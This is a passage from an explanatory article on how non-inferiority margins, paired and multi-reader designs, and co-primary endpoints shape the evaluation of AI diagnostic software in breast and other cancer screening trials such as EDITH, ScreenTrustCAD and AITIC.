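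The margin can also be too strict. In the heart attack study, the AI's specificity was 75.9% and the physicians' was 84.5%. With a margin of five points, a test that is 8.6 points worse cannot be shown to be non-inferior, however narrow the confidence interval. But the AI's sensitivity was 96.7%, compared with 68.3% for the physicians. Many doctors would accept the lower specificity for that gain where a missed case means an untreated blocked artery. Choi and colleagues leave the non-inferiority test out of their abstract.

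### Weighing missed disease against false alarms

Any pair of margins for sensitivity and specificity implies a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. In Kelly and colleagues' study, about 17 in 1,000 women had a cancer diagnosed within 39 months. For every 1,000 women screened, losing five points of sensitivity would therefore mean 0.9 more missed cancers, and losing five points of specificity 49 more false alarms. If the two losses are judged equally acceptable, one missed cancer counts as much as about 57 false alarms.

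In the liver study's internal evaluation, 58 of 84 lesions were cancers. With the same two margins, one missed cancer counts as less than half as bad as one false alarm. It is hard to imagine anyone holding both views, even allowing for the differences between the diseases and the follow-up tests. No one chose these implied values, which result from how common the disease was in each sample.

A team could instead first decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer, then use that ratio to derive the specificity margin from the sensitivity margin, or the reverse. If clinicians and patients would accept ten false alarms per missed cancer avoided, and the sensitivity margin is five points, the matching limit on false alarms in screening would be about nine per 1,000 women, or 0.9 points of specificity. The ten is invented, and people will disagree about the real number,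 but an explicit ratio is easier to debate than a margin of "5%" given without a reason.

### Google's NHS study

A non-inferiority margin can hide a drop in specificity, as the retrospective phase of Google's study shows. Kelly and colleagues drew 25,000 women from each of the five services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016, and analysed 115,973 after exclusions. The AI had higher sensitivity than the first reader and slightly lower specificity (0.943 against 0.952), which the researchers declared non-inferior.

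| | False alarms per 1,000 women without cancer |
|---|---|
| First reader | 48 |
| AI | 57 |
| Highest rate within the five-point margin | 98 |

The AI produced 9 extra false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, an increase of nearly a fifth. The margin allowed 50 extra, which would have more than doubled the first reader's rate. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that specificity can mask differences that look important when expressed as false-positive rates.

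The p-value for non-inferiority in specificity was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸¹. It was this small mostly because the margin was wide and the sample very large, so it does not show how similar the two specificities were. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −1.2 to −0.6. Because the whole interval is below zero, the AI's specificity was significantly worse, even though it met the criterion for non-inferiority.

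The average also combines two groups with opposite results. Among women attending for the first time, the AI recalled far fewer than the first reader, 7.1% against 11.8%. Among the other 86% of women, it recalled more, about 6.4% against 4.5% as calculated from the overall figures, or 19 more per 1,000. A programme that knew this might use the AI very differently for the two groups, but a single verdict of "non-inferior" doesn't show the difference.

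The AI may still be a good reader. It flagged 1.8 more cancers per 1,000 women than the first reader, with about five extra false alarms for each additional cancer, and many screening programmes would find that attractive. But the case for the AI rests on this trade-off, and the margin played no part in establishing whether it was a good one.

### EDITH's two recalls per 1,000

EDITH, the British randomised trial, has a much tighter limit of 2 extra recalls per 1,000 women screened. According to its ISRCTN entry, the investigators set this figure in consultation with researchers and with patient and public representatives. The entry does not include details of the discussion or any other figures the group considered, so outsiders cannot judge the reasoning. But members of the public can understand and dispute a limit expressed as recalls per 1,000 women. Zhang reports that about 2.1 million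 British women are screened each year, so the limit would allow about 4,200 extra recalls annually.

In the Google study, the AI's recall rate was 10 per 1,000 higher than the first reader's, five times EDITH's limit. But Kelly and colleagues assessed a single reader, whose opinion other people can overrule, whereas EDITH assesses the whole pathway after arbitration. An AI that flags 10 more women per 1,000 might cause hardly any extra recalls if the arbitrators reject most of its false alarms. A wider margin for a single reader is therefore defensible up to a point, although each flag still takes up an arbitrator's time.

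The trial divides clinic days equally among its three arms (double reading, AI as second reader and AI triage), and the investigators will compare each AI arm separately with double reading. About 30 centres will take part, and each will run all three arms with one randomly assigned AI product. At least one human reads every image, and at least two humans make the final decision. Women can opt out, according to the trial's page, the University of Warwick's *EDITH*. Near the end of the trial, the team will run the competing products on its stored mammograms to see which works best with each make of X-ray machine.

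The limit of 2 extra recalls per 1,000 women is stricter than it looks. Each arm should have about 220,000 women. If 4% are recalled, the 95% confidence interval for the difference will extend about 1.2 per 1,000 on either side, or further once the analysis allows for grouping by clinic day. The observed increase would therefore have to be below about 0.8 per 1,000 for the whole interval to stay under the limit. Recalls include women who turn out to have cancer, so if an AI arm detected one more cancer per 1,000, as the investigators hope, recalls of healthy women would have to fall slightly. An AI pathway that truly added one recall per 1,000, half the limit, would have only about a 40% chance of passing.

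For cancer detection, where the trial tests superiority, the investigators took their worthwhile difference of one extra cancer per 1,000 women from the early MASAI results. The registry entry gives an unusual null hypothesis, that the difference is less than one per 1,000, whereas an ordinary superiority test would use no difference. Taken literally, this means the observed gain would have to exceed about 1.5 per 1,000, and even MASAI's final gain of 1.4 would be too small. More likely, one per 1,000 is the difference the trial was designed to detect. An ordinary test would have about a 95% chance of detecting it, before any allowance for grouping. The statistical analysis plan should settle this before anyone sees the results.

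Recruitment began later than planned: the registry listed 1 May 2026 as the first enrolment date, but the University of Cambridge announced the start on 23 November. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed on 4 December that recruitment was under way. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the £10 million programme will enrol women over the next three years. There are no results yet.

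### When events are rarer than planned

EDITH's recall margin is absolute, a fixed number per 1,000 women, whereas MASAI's 20% margin for interval cancers is relative. When a trial is planned, either kind of margin can be converted into the other using the expected event rate. If the actual rate turns out to be different, the two margins are no longer equivalent.

Suppose investigators plan a trial expecting 3.0 interval cancers per 1,000 women, the default rate Kelly and colleagues assumed for British services, but observe 1.76, the rate in MASAI's control group. The sample sizes below assume 80% power and no true difference between AI and standard reading.

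| | Expected rate: 3.0 per 1,000 | Actual rate: 1.76 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase allowed by an absolute margin of 0.6 per 1,000 | 20% | 34% |
| Increase allowed by a relative margin of 20% | 0.60 per 1,000 | 0.35 per 1,000 |
| Women needed per group, absolute margin | 130,000 | 77,000 |
| Women needed per group, relative margin | 157,000 | 268,000 |

A low event rate makes a trial with an absolute margin more lenient and so easier to pass, whereas a trial with a relative margin keeps the same proportional standard but loses power. Investigators worried about failure therefore have a reason to prefer absolute margins.

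In *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues (2024) examined 88 non-inferiority trials presented at major heart conferences, 66 of which used an absolute margin. The researchers converted each eligible margin into a ratio using the event rate the trial's investigators had expected, then applied that ratio to the observed rate. This changed the result in 11 of 48 comparisons. In ten of these, non-inferiority could no longer be claimed, and none of the ten papers had included a caution in its conclusions.

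The most extreme case was CLASP IID. Its investigators expected events in 25% of the control group and set a margin of 15 percentage points, which allowed up to 1.6 times as many events with the new treatment. Only 4.8% of the control group had an event. At that rate, the 15-point margin allowed about four times as many events, while keeping the original ratio would have allowed fewer than three extra points. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 5.1 points, well within the 15-point margin but above the recalculated one. A trial of 180 patients therefore could not rule out a large relative increase, even though the new treatment had slightly fewer events, at 3.4%.

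According to the FDA's guidance, relative measures may be more stable when event rates differ between populations. Greco and colleagues recommend using a relative margin, either instead of an absolute margin or alongside it. This seems right for rare harms such as interval cancers. A relative margin matters less for EDITH's recall limit, because British recall rates are well known. Two extra recalls per 1,000 women would be a 6% increase at a service that recalls 3.2% of women and a 4% increase at one that recalls 4.9%.

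Sensitivity has a similar problem because it depends heavily on the reference standard. In the London study, five points is about a tenth of the human pathway's sensitivity if the reference standard includes 39 months of follow-up, but about a twentieth if it includes only cancers from the original screening round. A margin in percentage points therefore means little until the investigators have fixed the length of follow-up.

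### The case for wide margins

Tighter margins require larger samples. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing one subgroup of women against a five-point margin takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. By the same reasoning, a two-point margin would take over six times as many, up to about 94,000 examinations for each subgroup. Cushnan and colleagues point out that software changes quickly and that a full trial of every product and version is impractical. If the only acceptable study is impractical to run, hospitals may buy software with no comparative evidence.

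The shortage of radiologists adds a moral argument. Chen and Shi defend non-inferiority trials because health systems have limited resources. A patient who waits weeks for a specialist to read a scan is not getting the care used as the comparator.

In *Incentives and Noninferiority Designs*, Matson argues instead that margins should reflect the largest loss patients and clinicians would tolerate, regardless of the effect on enrolment. Academic researchers also have a reason to prefer wide margins, since a trial that is almost bound to succeed is easier to publish in a leading journal. His example is EVERDAC, which tested whether patients in shock could safely go without an early arterial catheter, a tube used to monitor blood pressure. The margin was five percentage points of mortality, far more than a monitoring device could plausibly change. Similarly, under the European draft, investigators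 should state when no feasible trial can rule out a loss that matters, rather than pick a margin they can achieve.

The shortage of radiologists is a good reason to accept a known loss in return for a known benefit, but a weaker reason to leave the size of the loss uncertain. It is also a poor reason to accept more false alarms, because they create work for the same specialists, first in arbitration and then in the clinics that see recalled women. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix*, a response to the start of EDITH, warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

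A narrow margin for sensitivity requires a very large trial, because cancers are rare in screening. A trial needs far fewer participants to measure specificity precisely, because nearly everyone screened is free of cancer. Kelly and colleagues had almost 114,000 women without cancer and could measure the difference in specificity to within about 0.3 percentage points. They could have set a specificity margin of 1.5 points without recruiting anyone else, and Google's system would still have passed.

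## When humans and AI read the same images

A narrow sensitivity margin requires many cancers, but a study can include fewer if both pathways assess the same patients (a paired design). In a trial with separate groups, one group may by chance contain more cancers that are hard to see, and the confidence interval has to allow for that. Pairing removes much of this chance variation because both pathways assess the same difficult cases.

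### Why only the disagreements count

The table shows an invented study with 200 cancers.

| | AI pathway finds | AI pathway misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathway finds | 150 | 14 | 164 |
| Human pathway misses | 10 | 26 | 36 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The humans have a sensitivity of 82% and the AI pathway 80%. The 150 cancers that both found raise the two sensitivities equally, and the 26 that both missed lower them equally, so neither number affects the difference. It comes entirely from the 24 discordant cases, the cancers that only one pathway found. If b is the number that only the humans found, c the number that only the AI pathway found, and n the total number of cancers:

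difference = (c − b) ÷ n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n

The difference here is −2 points, with a standard error of 2.45 points. The Wald interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from −6.8 to +2.8. The lower limit is below −5, so this study has not shown non-inferiority with a margin of five points. With 600 cancers in the same proportions, the interval would run from −4.8 to +0.8, and the study would show that the AI pathway is non-inferior.

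If the two sensitivities had instead come from separate groups of 200 cancers each, the interval would run from −9.7 to +5.7, and matching the paired study's precision would take about five times as many cancers in total. The paired design needs fewer patients partly because each patient serves in both groups, and partly because humans and software tend to find the same cancers. If they missed cancers independently, they would disagree on about 62 of the 200 instead of 24, and pairing would only halve the number of patients needed.

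The sample-size formula for a paired study therefore depends on how often the pathways disagree:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [share discordant − (true difference)²] ÷ (margin − true loss)²

If the pathways are equally sensitive and disagree on 12% of cancers, a paired study with a five-point margin needs about 380 cancers for 80% power. The unpaired trial described earlier needed about 2,000 across its two groups. But if the AI pathway is two points less sensitive, the paired study needs about 1,040, and one with 600 cancers has only a 57% chance of showing non-inferiority.

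Researchers have to guess the rate of disagreement before they have any results. Warren and colleagues started from the 84.5% agreement between first and second human readers on cancers, and planned for a worse case of 70%. In their simulations, which included arbitration, 200 cancers gave 80% power and 275 gave more than 90%. The two pathways in their study shared a first reader, and the pathways' final decisions seldom differed. The width of the published interval for the difference in sensitivity (−0.7 to +3.2 points) implies disagreement on only about 7% of the 723 cancers.

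A high rate of agreement with readers does not show that the software is accurate. Obuchowski and Bullen's *Statistical considerations for testing an AI algorithm* discusses software that removes clearly normal lung scans so that radiologists read only the rest. Some studies of such tools measure how often the software agrees with readers, without checking who was right. Suppose the software's sensitivity is 94% and the prevalence of cancer is 4%. By Obuchowski and Bullen's formula, with their figures for readers' accuracy, raising the software's specificity from 30% to 50% would lower its agreement with the readers' positive calls from 73% to 56%. The software would look worse on this measure because it had correctly cleared more of the scans that readers had wrongly called positive.

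### What the net difference hides

Many paired studies use McNemar's test, which compares the two discordant counts. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026), for example, applies it to photographs of the back of the eye, separately for diseased and healthy images. The ordinary test looks for any difference, not for non-inferiority. In the invented study, the p-value is about 0.41 with 200 cancers and about 0.16 with 600. Neither result is significant, but the study with 600 cancers meets the five-point margin and the smaller one does not.

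Two pathways can also detect similar numbers of cancers but find many of them in different patients. When Kelly and colleagues simulated AI as second reader, the AI pathway found 231 cancers that double reading missed, but missed 40 that double reading found. The researchers classed 35 of those 40 as high risk. A health service would want to know what the 40 had in common, because changing the software or the arbitration rules might help detect some of them.

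Studies also differ in what they count as finding a cancer. Warren and colleagues' AI recalled 27% of the women with later interval cancers but marked the right place in only 16%. When results are counted per woman, a recall is a success even if the software marked the wrong place. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) therefore analysed cancers both by breast and by individual lesion.

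### Small samples

The Wald interval is unreliable when there are few discordant cases. If a study has 40 cancers and the pathways agree on all of them, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The AI would then pass any margin, however narrow.

Jun-mo Nam and Toshiro Tango published better methods in the late 1990s. Nam's test calculates the standard error by assuming that the AI is worse by the full margin, instead of using the observed difference. Tango's confidence interval contains every difference that a test of this kind would not reject. For 40 cancers with no disagreements, the interval runs from −8.8 to +8.8 points. For the invented study of 200 cancers, it runs from −7.1 to +3.0, close to the Wald result, so the choice of method matters mostly in small studies and subgroups.

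### How many women 600 cancers require

The number of women a study must screen to include 600 cancers depends on which cancers it counts. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study, counted 2,033 cancers, including interval cancers within two years, in 249,402 screenings. The table compares its cancer rate with those in ScreenTrustCAD (the Stockholm study) and the Google study of five NHS services.

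| Cancers counted | Rate per 1,000 | Screenings needed for 600 cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (ScreenTrustCAD) | 4.8 | 124,000 |
| Also interval cancers within 24 months (Denmark) | 8.2 | 74,000 |
| Also next-round cancers, within 39 months (NHS) | 17.3 | 35,000 |

Longer follow-up delays a study's results and may not cut its cost as sharply as it appears to. Many of the additional cancers are ones that neither pathway detects, so the proportions in the invented table would change. A retrospective study can avoid screening so many women by selecting cancers from an archive, but its sample then no longer resembles a screening population.

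### ScreenTrustCAD

ScreenTrustCAD (2023) was an early prospective test of a paired design in working clinics. It found only 269 cancers among 55,581 women, but its results were precise because the pathways rarely disagreed. The numbers below are calculated from the totals in Dembrower and colleagues' report.

| Compared with two radiologists | One radiologist plus AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers both strategies found | 242 | 227 |
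| Cancers only the AI strategy found | 19 | 19 |
| Cancers only two radiologists found | 8 | 23 |
| Ratio of cancers found (95% interval) | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) |

The study used the ratio of the two strategies' sensitivities because the total number of cancers, which nobody knew, cancels out.

With the 15% margin, the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 0.85, and it was well above that for both AI strategies. If the paired study had instead used two separate groups of 55,581 women, the same observed detection rates would have given an interval of about 0.88 to 1.24 for one radiologist plus AI. Matching the paired study's precision would have taken more than a million women in each group.

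Dembrower and colleagues based the margin on an earlier finding that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. Variation between readers is a poor reason for accepting a loss of sensitivity (see the previous section), and here it made the margin very wide for such a precise study. One radiologist plus AI could have found 225 cancers to the radiologists' 250 and still been declared non-inferior, provided the two strategies disagreed on no more than about 40 cancers.

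The researchers also declared one radiologist plus AI superior, with a p-value of 0.017. They describe their superiority tests as two-sided, but a one-sided calculation on these counts gives 0.017. The two-sided value is about 0.034, and an exact McNemar test on 19 cancers against 8 gives 0.052. The evidence is strong for non-inferiority but borderline for superiority.

### What a paired trial cannot observe

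Because a flag from any of ScreenTrustCAD's three readers could lead to a recall, doctors diagnosed and treated the 19 women whose cancers only the AI had flagged. With two radiologists and no AI, some of those cancers would probably have become interval cancers, others would have been found at the next screening round, and a few might never have caused illness. Nobody can now find out how many would have fallen into each group.

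Longer follow-up does not solve this. Interval cancers that appear later are ones that all three readers missed or the consensus panel dismissed, so they count equally against every strategy. The researchers planned to study the dismissed cases, but they acknowledge that they cannot compare interval cancer rates with this design. MASAI could compare them because its control group had no AI readings.

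Retrospective paired studies have the opposite problem. The women in Kelly and colleagues' study received ordinary care, so their interval cancers appeared, and the AI flagged 25% of them on the earlier mammograms. Among the flagged cancers whose location the researchers could check, it marked the exact lesion in 58%. But, as in any retrospective study, it is uncertain how many of the flags would have led to an earlier diagnosis.

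The pathways in a prospective paired trial can also influence each other. ScreenTrustCAD's consensus panel saw the AI's output for every case it discussed, including those only a radiologist had flagged, so the comparator was not quite standard care. When only the AI had flagged a woman, the panel knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the panel more likely to dismiss the flag, which would lead the trial to underestimate the AI's performance. The result for AI alone is harder to interpret, because the panel in a real AI-only service would have no first readings from radiologists.

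Paired trials can also miss changes in how people read. Obuchowski and Bullen point out that if software removed half of the normal scans from a radiologist's list, the proportion with cancer would nearly double and the remaining normal scans would be harder to read. Radiologists might start calling more scans positive. A trial in which they still read every scan cannot measure this effect.

### Several readers and a shared set of cases

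Comparing AI with one radiologist shows little about radiologists in general. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several readers assess the same cases, so researchers can separately estimate how much the choice of readers and the choice of cases affect the result. If the AI is an aid, each reader usually assesses the cases both with and without it.

Zhao, Packer and colleagues reviewed 34 such studies in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025). The studies had a median of between five and six readers and about 160 cases. Most separated the two readings by one week to six months so that readers would forget the cases, but four let readers revise their first answers after seeing the AI's output. There were concerns about bias in half of the studies.

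A common statistical mistake is to treat every reading as independent. Suppose ten readers each assess 100 cancers with and without AI, giving 1,000 pairs of readings. Sensitivity is one percentage point lower with AI, and the two readings disagree in 20% of pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −3.8 to +1.8 points, and the AI-assisted readings would meet a five-point non-inferiority margin. But when the AI misleads one reader on an image, it will often mislead others. If the effects of AI on any two readers of the same image have a correlation of only 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the interval runs from −5.6 to +3.6. The study then fails to show non-inferiority, even before allowing for differences between readers.

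Similar clustering occurs whenever the same people make many decisions. Warren and colleagues' 22 readers arbitrated in pairs, and a cautious pair would tend to be cautious about every case, so the researchers used a standard error that grouped the decisions by pair.

For AUCs, *Hypothesis Testing in Noninferiority and Equivalence MRMC ROC Studies* sets out the usual test. It adds the margin to the difference in mean AUC and divides by a standard error whose square has two parts:

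(standard error)² = V ÷ J + C

V is the variance of the difference from reader to reader, J is the number of readers, and C is the uncertainty from the choice of cases, which all the readers share. Recruiting more readers reduces the reader term but not C. A worked example compares two kinds of MRI scan with a margin of 0.02, assuming that the new one is better by 0.04. If readers vary modestly in how much they benefit, three readers would need 710 cases for 80% power, five would need 213, ten would need 118 and fifteen would need 97. Going from three readers to five therefore reduces the number of cases by about 500, but going from ten to fifteen reduces it by only about 20.

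Very small panels also need a larger multiplier because V is itself uncertain. The multiplier can rise from 1.96 to 4.3 with three readers, compared with at most 2.3 with ten. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biparametric MRI for Detecting Prostate Cancer* (2025) tested non-inferiority as a secondary aim, but its sample-size calculation required only three readers and 98 men, enough to detect a 20% difference in mean AUC. A study of that size can usually rule out only a very large loss in AUC.

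### These readers or readers in general

The formula treats the readers as a random sample from a larger population. Researchers can instead treat them as a fixed group, which leaves variation between readers out of the calculation and usually gives a narrower interval. The conclusion then applies only to the readers who took part. That may be enough for a hospital testing software on its whole radiology team, but a company selling the software nationally needs the random-reader analysis.

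A random-reader analysis still depends on whether the participating readers resemble the wider population. Volunteers from one teaching hospital are not a random sample of a country's radiologists, and the calculation cannot correct for that. Most studies have to generalise from a handful of readers, but Taib and colleagues had assessments from 1,258 trained readers in a British quality-assurance programme. The choice of readers should therefore add very little uncertainty to a comparison with their average.

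Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, tried to estimate how often a fixed AI system would agree with a future pathologist, using data from five readers. Average agreement was almost identical whether or not the readers had seen another algorithm's suggestions (54.7% in both conditions), although about a fifth of individual readings changed from agreement to disagreement or the reverse. Estimates of the absolute level of agreement ranged from roughly 41% to 65%, depending on the assumptions. Olayinka did not claim equivalence between the two conditions because nobody had set an equivalence margin.

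### What "non-inferior to the average reader" means

The best-known early example is a 2019 study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, which compared a mammography system with 101 radiologists. According to a summary by the Dutch hospital Radboudumc (2019), the AI had an AUC of 0.840 and the radiologists averaged 0.814. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.055, so the AI was non-inferior at a margin of 0.05 and narrowly missed superiority. An AI with an AUC of about 0.79 and an equally wide interval would also have been non-inferior.

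The average reader is a statistical construct, and about 39 of the 101 radiologists did better than the AI, whose AUC was higher than those of the other 61.4%. A clinic staffed by radiologists like those 39 could lose accuracy by relying on the software. The average also describes radiologists reading alone, and a screening service that uses two readers and arbitration should perform better than its average member. Reader studies may underestimate even single readers, as a later section explains. In a later study listed by Ciurescu and colleagues, the AI had an AUC of 0.83, while the radiologists who interpreted the same screens had 0.93.

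PANORAMA is a larger recent study of pancreatic cancer detection on CT scans. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025) reports results for 68 radiologists from 12 countries, who read scans from 391 patients. The AI had an AUC of 0.92 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.94) and the radiologists averaged 0.88 (0.85 to 0.91). The protocol specified a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.05, followed by a superiority test, and the AI passed both. The p-value for superiority was 0.001 even though the two intervals overlap. This is possible because both AUCs come from the same patients, so an unusually difficult set of scans would tend to lower both.

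PANORAMA is good evidence that this AI is better than a typical radiologist at ranking such scans by how suspicious they are. But 37% of the patients in the reader study had pancreatic cancer, far more than in routine practice, and the AUC doesn't show how the AI would perform at a hospital's chosen threshold.

With a wide enough margin, an AI can be non-inferior to radiologists who are clearly better. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025), the AI had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists 0.95. The lower confidence limit for the difference was −0.078, which was within the study's margin of 0.10 but outside the 0.05 margin used in the breast and pancreatic studies. The paper reports a p-value of 0.044 with its claim of non-inferiority. Based on the published limit, a test against the margin should give a p-value of about 0.001, while an ordinary test for any difference should give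 one close to 0.04. The reported value therefore seems to come from the ordinary test, which would make it evidence that the AI was significantly worse.

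## Testing missed disease and false alarms together

Setting an AI system's threshold to miss fewer cancers causes more false alarms, and vice versa, so the makers of a mediocre system could pass a non-inferiority test on sensitivity alone, or on specificity alone, by choosing a threshold that favors that measure.

### The same software at two thresholds

Suppose an AI system scores mammograms from 100 women with cancer and 1,000 women without it. The figures are invented.

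| AI score | Women with cancer | Women without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 70 | 30 |
| 7–8 | 15 | 70 |
| 5–6 | 8 | 200 |
| 1–4 | 7 | 700 |

A human reader of the same images has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. If the AI flags scores of 7 and above, its sensitivity is 85% and its specificity 90%. If it flags only scores of 9 and above, its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity 97%. The AI beats the human on one measure at each threshold, but a trial with a five-point margin on both measures should fail it at either. Its specificity is five points below the human's at the lower threshold, and its sensitivity is ten points below at the higher one. The trial needs to test both measures because software that flagged every woman would have a sensitivity of 100%.

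Changing the threshold cannot raise both sensitivity and specificity, so a gain in both is much stronger evidence of improved discrimination than a gain in only one. *ESR Essentials* describes a reader study in which AI support raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. It also cites a review of 16 studies in which AI working alone generally had higher sensitivity than radiologists and slightly lower specificity. A low threshold could explain at least part of that pattern.

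Two readers with equal AUCs can also differ greatly at the threshold a clinic uses. For example, suppose two invented readers have bell-shaped score distributions and an AUC of 0.90 each. Reader A's scores vary more among women with cancer than among healthy women, while reader B's vary less. At a specificity of 95%, A has a sensitivity of 66% and B has 51%. At a specificity of 70%, A has 88% and B has 92%. A screening programme can't recall 30% of healthy women, so B's higher sensitivity at that specificity is of no use to it, but still offsets A's advantage in the AUC.

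When AI clears images before anyone reads them, non-inferiority is easier to show for specificity than for sensitivity. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) used 390 mammography images from Emory University in Atlanta, 119 of them with cancer, to calculate what would have happened if a publicly available AI model had cleared some of the images.

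| Share of cancer-free images the AI clears | Sensitivity of AI plus radiologist | Specificity of AI plus radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| None (radiologist alone) | 76% | 77% |
| 10% | 76% | 78% |
| 50% | 70% | 88% |
| 70% | 62% | 93% |

The AI can only cancel recalls here, so specificity cannot fall. A hospital therefore could not use a non-inferiority test on specificity to judge whether the tool was safe. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images as before, which Mastrianni and colleagues consider unlikely.

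### Rules for combining two tests

Investigators can require a new test to pass on both sensitivity and specificity. *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints* (2019) calls this the standard approach in confirmatory diagnostic studies, citing a European guideline from 2009. That guideline, written for diagnostic agents, is now under revision, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Concept paper on the revision of the Guideline on Clinical Evaluation* (2026).

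This rule needs no correction for multiple testing, because an AI system must pass on both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a system misses unacceptably many cancers but has excellent specificity. It will almost certainly pass on specificity, but it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing on sensitivity, and so at most a 2.5% chance of passing overall.

Requiring a trial to succeed on both sensitivity and specificity lowers its power. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), written for drugs, gives an example in which two independent endpoints with 80% power each have only a 64% chance of both succeeding. With 90% power each, the chance is 81%, but raising the power of a test from 80% to 90% takes about a third more patients. The loss may be small in screening, where the many women without cancer can bring the power for specificity close to 100%.

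Some statisticians have suggested relaxing the significance level for each test to recover the lost power. The FDA rejects this, and the objection is especially strong for diagnostics because moving a diagnostic system's threshold can make it very good on one measure and bad on the other. Only the test on the bad measure then protects patients.

If passing on either endpoint is enough, the investigators have two chances of a false success, and the error rate nearly doubles, from 2.5% to 4.9%. They can correct this by testing each endpoint at 1.25%. Requiring only one pass may suit a burn treatment that could either speed healing or reduce scarring, but it is a poor rule for a diagnostic test because, even with the correction, someone could choose a threshold that guarantees a pass on one endpoint.

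Investigators can also test in a fixed order, starting with sensitivity at the full 2.5% level and testing specificity only if sensitivity passes. They need no correction for multiple testing if they set the order in advance. But the trial could then support a claim of non-inferior sensitivity even if the system fails on specificity, so readers need to see both results.

Investigators can also pair superiority on one endpoint with non-inferiority on the other, as in EDITH. If both tests must pass, each can again use the full 2.5% significance level. Testing for superiority on detection and non-inferiority on false alarms suits an AI meant to find more cancers, since the trial must show some gain to justify any extra false alarms. For an AI meant to reduce false alarms, superiority would be tested on false alarms and non-inferiority on detection.

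None of these rules covers a team that tries several thresholds on the trial data and reports the best one. *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (2021) covers a related case, comparing several candidate tests against minimum values for sensitivity and specificity. Requiring each candidate to pass on both measures needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but testing several candidates does. The simplest protection is to fix one threshold before the trial begins.

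### AITIC: more cancers and more recalls

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, passed on one endpoint and failed on another. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues reported it in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). Between March 2022 and January 2024 they screened 31,301 women and assessed every examination with two strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara, the system used in MASAI, cleared examinations scoring 1 to 7 without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

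OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the non-inferiority margin as a 5% relative difference.

| | Standard | AI strategy | Relative change (95% interval) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist readings | 62,602 | 22,768 | −63.6% | |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 | +15.2% (+6.6% to +24.4%) | No lower than −5% |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% (+9.0% to +20.6%) | No higher than +5% |

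The AI strategy was non-inferior for cancer detection and then passed a superiority test, but it failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. The abstract calls the recall rate "not noninferior", which could also describe an inconclusive result, but this result was conclusive because the whole confidence interval lies above the 5% margin. That margin allowed about 2.4 extra recalls per 1,000 women, close to EDITH's limit of 2, and the trial found about 7.

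The trial therefore failed by its own registered hypothesis. According to trials.co's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, a copy of the registry entry, the investigators expected to cut workload by more than half without inferior detection or recall rates. The entry defines workload as the number of readings multiplied by the average reading time, but the 63.6% reduction counts only readings. Total reading time may well have fallen by less, because the examinations left for the radiologists were the more suspicious ones.

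The extra recalls must have come from the 11,384 examinations that radiologists read with the AI's help, because the AI cleared the other 19,917. Standard reading in Córdoba has no consensus discussion, and if the AI strategy had none either, nobody was there to reject weak flags the way arbitrators did in the London study. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, an earlier simulation projected a 62.6% cut in workload, almost the same as in AITIC, but with 25.1% fewer false positives. A simulation cannot capture how radiologists respond to an AI's prompts.

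Clearing examinations without a human reading also meant missing some cancers. Of the 198 cancers that standard reading found, the AI had scored 11 (5.6%) as low-risk. The total number missed is unknown, because a cancer that the AI cleared and both standard readers missed would not appear in the results.

### Two-dimensional mammography and tomosynthesis

The trial included 17,333 women who had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 who had digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays taken at several angles. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, a later copy of the registration, describes the women as randomly assigned to the equipment, so differences between the groups are unlikely to be due to differences in the patients.

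Workload fell by similar amounts, 62.1% with ordinary mammography and 65.5% with tomosynthesis. With ordinary mammography, the AI strategy detected 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. These differences amount to about 28 cancers and 225 recalls, nearly all of the trial's increase in both. With tomosynthesis, detection and recalls hardly changed.

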